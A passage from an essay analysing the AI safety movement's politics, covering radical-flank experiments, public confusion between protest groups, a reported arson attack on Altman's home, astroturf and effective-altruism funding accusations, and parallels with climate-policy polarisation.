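- Its aims were either moderate or radical. For example, it wanted to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years, or to end all use of them within one year.

Participants then rated both groups. They liked the moderate group slightly more if they had first read about a group with radical tactics.

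| Rating of the moderate group | After a group with radical tactics | After a group with peaceful tactics |
|---|---:|---:|
| Support, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.25 | 5.01 |
| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 73.15 | 69.31 |
| Willingness to act, climate (100-point scale) | 53.13 | 48.88 |

The gains in support were small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's ratings vary). Participants seem to have judged the moderate group by contrast. After reading about stones and bottles, they considered its demonstrations less radical and felt they had more in common with it. Their willingness to support wider climate policies did not fall. However, radical tactics reduced support for the groups that used them. In the first experiment, support for the radical group was 2.99 out of 7, compared with 3.94 for the peaceful version of the group.

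The first group's aims had no significant effect on support for the second group. AI campaigners sometimes hope that a demand to ban superintelligence will make compulsory safety tests look modest. This evidence suggests that Yudkowsky's peaceful campaign for an extreme measure would do little to help a group with milder demands. But participants rated groups rather than bills, and a legislator choosing between two proposals may compare them more directly.

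Other evidence is mixed. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments with invented newspaper articles, one about protests over food at a British university and one about opposition to fracking in the United States. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in the first experiment, but in the second its only effect was to reduce support for the radicals. Surveys before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway in November 2022 suggested that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil increased support for Friends of the Earth. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments, also by Willer and Feinberg with a colleague, in which extreme protests made people identify less with the movement responsible.

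Moderates can also use radicals in private negotiations. Kretschmer gives the example of feminists in Texas who wanted to add equality for women to the state constitution. They told conservative lawmakers that they too were enemies of the radicals, exaggerating the division, and won support for a narrow measure. Encode could try this with a senator who is frightened of Stop AI. The tactic would be risky for a group that later needed the radicals' help, since the radicals would probably hear about it.

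### Telling the groups apart

The contrast works only if people notice two groups. Simpson and colleagues gave participants clear descriptions and checked that they understood them. They also warned that opponents might cancel or even reverse the benefit by persuading the public that the moderates and radicals belong together.

Even people who follow AI closely can confuse the groups, and those who see only an occasional headline about AI protests are unlikely to do better. After Transformer published its guide, PauseAI supporters complained that it labelled them "anti-AI", when many of them like technology and object only to artificial general intelligence. Transformer then added a clarification.

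On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Transformer reported that people in AI safety quickly did the same, but that many Reddit and Instagram users cheered. Their reaction resembled some people's admiration for the man accused of killing a health insurance executive in 2024.

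The people who cheered seem to have been reacting to a rich executive, and showed little interest in which group the suspect knew or what he believed about superintelligence. They are a poor sample of the public, because people horrified by an attack may not post about it. A survey asking people to match PauseAI, Stop AI and Pull the Plug with their aims and tactics would be a better test. Until someone runs one, moderate groups cannot count on the public to tell them apart from radical ones.

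Some organisations protect themselves by cutting ties quickly. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety dismissed Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, because clips had emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down. The dismissal may have protected the Center's reputation, but Sherman then founded his own organisation, which gave the public one more group to tell apart.

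### The astroturf charge

Opponents can attack a broad alliance by saying that it is not what it seems. Astroturf is a paid campaign that poses as a popular one. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a partisan article aimed at conservatives, the charge is that effective altruists created Humans First to win over the American right. The article makes several claims of fact:

- Two employees of the Center for AI Safety, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated Humans First in California, and set up a related lobbying organisation two months later.
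- The Center has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving.
- Joe Allen, an associate of Bannon, was a co-founder of Humans First and now has the title of senior fellow.
- Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute invited Allen to a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026, where about 90 political and civic leaders produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

All of these could be true without making the movement fake. The Dossier accepts that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who both signed the declaration, probably hold their views sincerely and reached them in their own way. It says the organisers "harvested" these views, but organisers of any campaign look for people who already agree with them. Humans First is also open about its interest in the left, since McCoy's title is head of its "Left Coalition".

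The article's accusation of censorship is even weaker. It describes safety rules as a disguised attempt to control what AI systems may say, but the activities it attributes to Humans First are town halls and support for state "AI Bill of Rights" laws. It quotes no proposal from the group to restrict political speech.

The complaint about openness deserves more attention. According to The Dossier, Humans First calls itself a movement of "everyday people" but does not name its founders on its website. If so, the omission makes the charge easier to believe. The same standard applies to Leading the Future, the industry's much richer political fund.

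### Effective altruists' money

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made a larger accusation in 2026, that effective altruists had planned a campaign to slow AI development and had used the attack on Hugging Face, the July petition by AI company employees and Coxon's resignation to promote it. Like The Dossier, it did not print a response from the people it accused.

Its best evidence is about timing. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his resignation on an account that was less than a week old. Encode's general counsel and Kokotajlo were among the first three people to share the posts. This suggests that Coxon planned his announcement and told some people in advance, as someone who resigns in protest might well do, but it does not show that anyone told him what to say.

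Much of the remaining evidence is personal connections, including old accounts on an effective altruism forum, former employers, a marriage and past relationships. For example, the Review notes that Page Hedley, who helps lead a non-profit that supported the petition, was a director of Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from a fund linked to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud. But his company, FTX, collapsed in 2022, before Hedley became a director.

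Tracing connections between people can make almost anyone look like part of a plot. Peter Thiel co-founded both the Stanford Review and the software company Palantir, and in September 2026 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, also attacked effective altruism. Thiel's link to both organizations is a poor reason to conclude that he arranged the two attacks.

The legislative record also fits badly with a single plan. The Stanford Review lists the FRONTIER Act among the events that followed the attack on Hugging Face, but Trahan and Obernolte had published the bill's first draft more than a month before the attack. The Review adds that Obernolte and Lieu both received donations from Anthropic. But the two men disagreed about the June draft, and Encode and ARI disagreed about the revised bill, so neither the politicians nor the groups seem to have been following one set of instructions.

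The accusation is more reasonable as a complaint about concentrated funding. A few donors, including Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, pay for many of the organisations that warn about AI, investigate it and propose laws. METR and Redwood Research, which published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, have close ties to effective altruism. OpenAI and Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so METR and Redwood did not invent it. But a legislator who hears the same recommendation from five organisations should know if one donor funds all five.

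Sankar's version is less specific. According to The Free Press Journal, he argued that effective altruists are trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, and cited Bankman-Fried as an example of self-interest disguised as concern for humanity. Bankman-Fried's fraud is a good reason to examine what effective altruists do with money, but it isn't evidence about whether anyone can control a superintelligent system. Sankar also has an interest in how governments regulate AI, because Palantir sells AI software.

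Effective altruists are unpopular on the left as well. Transformer quoted a former Biden administration official as saying that Silicon Valley sees them as almost as left-wing as Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". Their money can therefore hurt an alliance's standing with either the left or the right. A narrow message would not solve this problem, since the Review attacked METR and Redwood even though they work mainly on catastrophic risks.

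### The climate comparison

Campaigners who want the AI safety movement to avoid other causes often point to climate change, as *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* does. They fear that concern about AI will become tied to one party. Climate policy did become partisan in the United States, but the order of events makes it hard to blame this mainly on climate campaigners taking up other causes.

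The Green New Deal, which combined climate policy with guaranteed jobs, housing and health care, may have widened the partisan gap on global warming but could not have created it. The plan did not reach Congress until 2019, and the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap found in Gallup polls that Democratic and Republican voters had already moved further apart on the issue between 2001 and 2010. The gap grew even though two Republican presidential candidates had backed climate action. George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect in 1988, and John McCain supported a limit on emissions in 2008.

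Researchers have offered other explanations. McCright and Dunlap stressed that conservative think tanks and the fossil fuel industry spread doubt about the science. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula emphasised party cues, the signals voters take from politicians they like or dislike. They argued that news reports prominently featured Democrats who called for action, and that Republican voters reacted against them. Climate policy also required taxes and regulation, which many conservatives disliked even before anyone linked climate policy to housing.

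AI campaigners could face each of these problems even with a narrow message. A treaty to stop superintelligence would require a great deal of regulation, and the AI industry has the money to spread doubt. The best-known bill to ban superintelligence comes from Sanders and Casar, who are both on the left. Trump has compared warnings about AI to the claims of Russian interference in American elections, which he also calls a hoax. A Republican voter could pick a side from these cues without hearing anything about data centres or jobs.

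But voters had not divided that way by the autumn of 2026, when Shor found that large majorities in both parties favoured immediate government action. Bannon, Blackburn and Hawley were giving Republicans a different cue from Trump's. If Merkley and Stecula are right, campaigners who want to avoid a partisan divide should worry less about how many harms they mention than about whether politicians from both parties are mentioning them.
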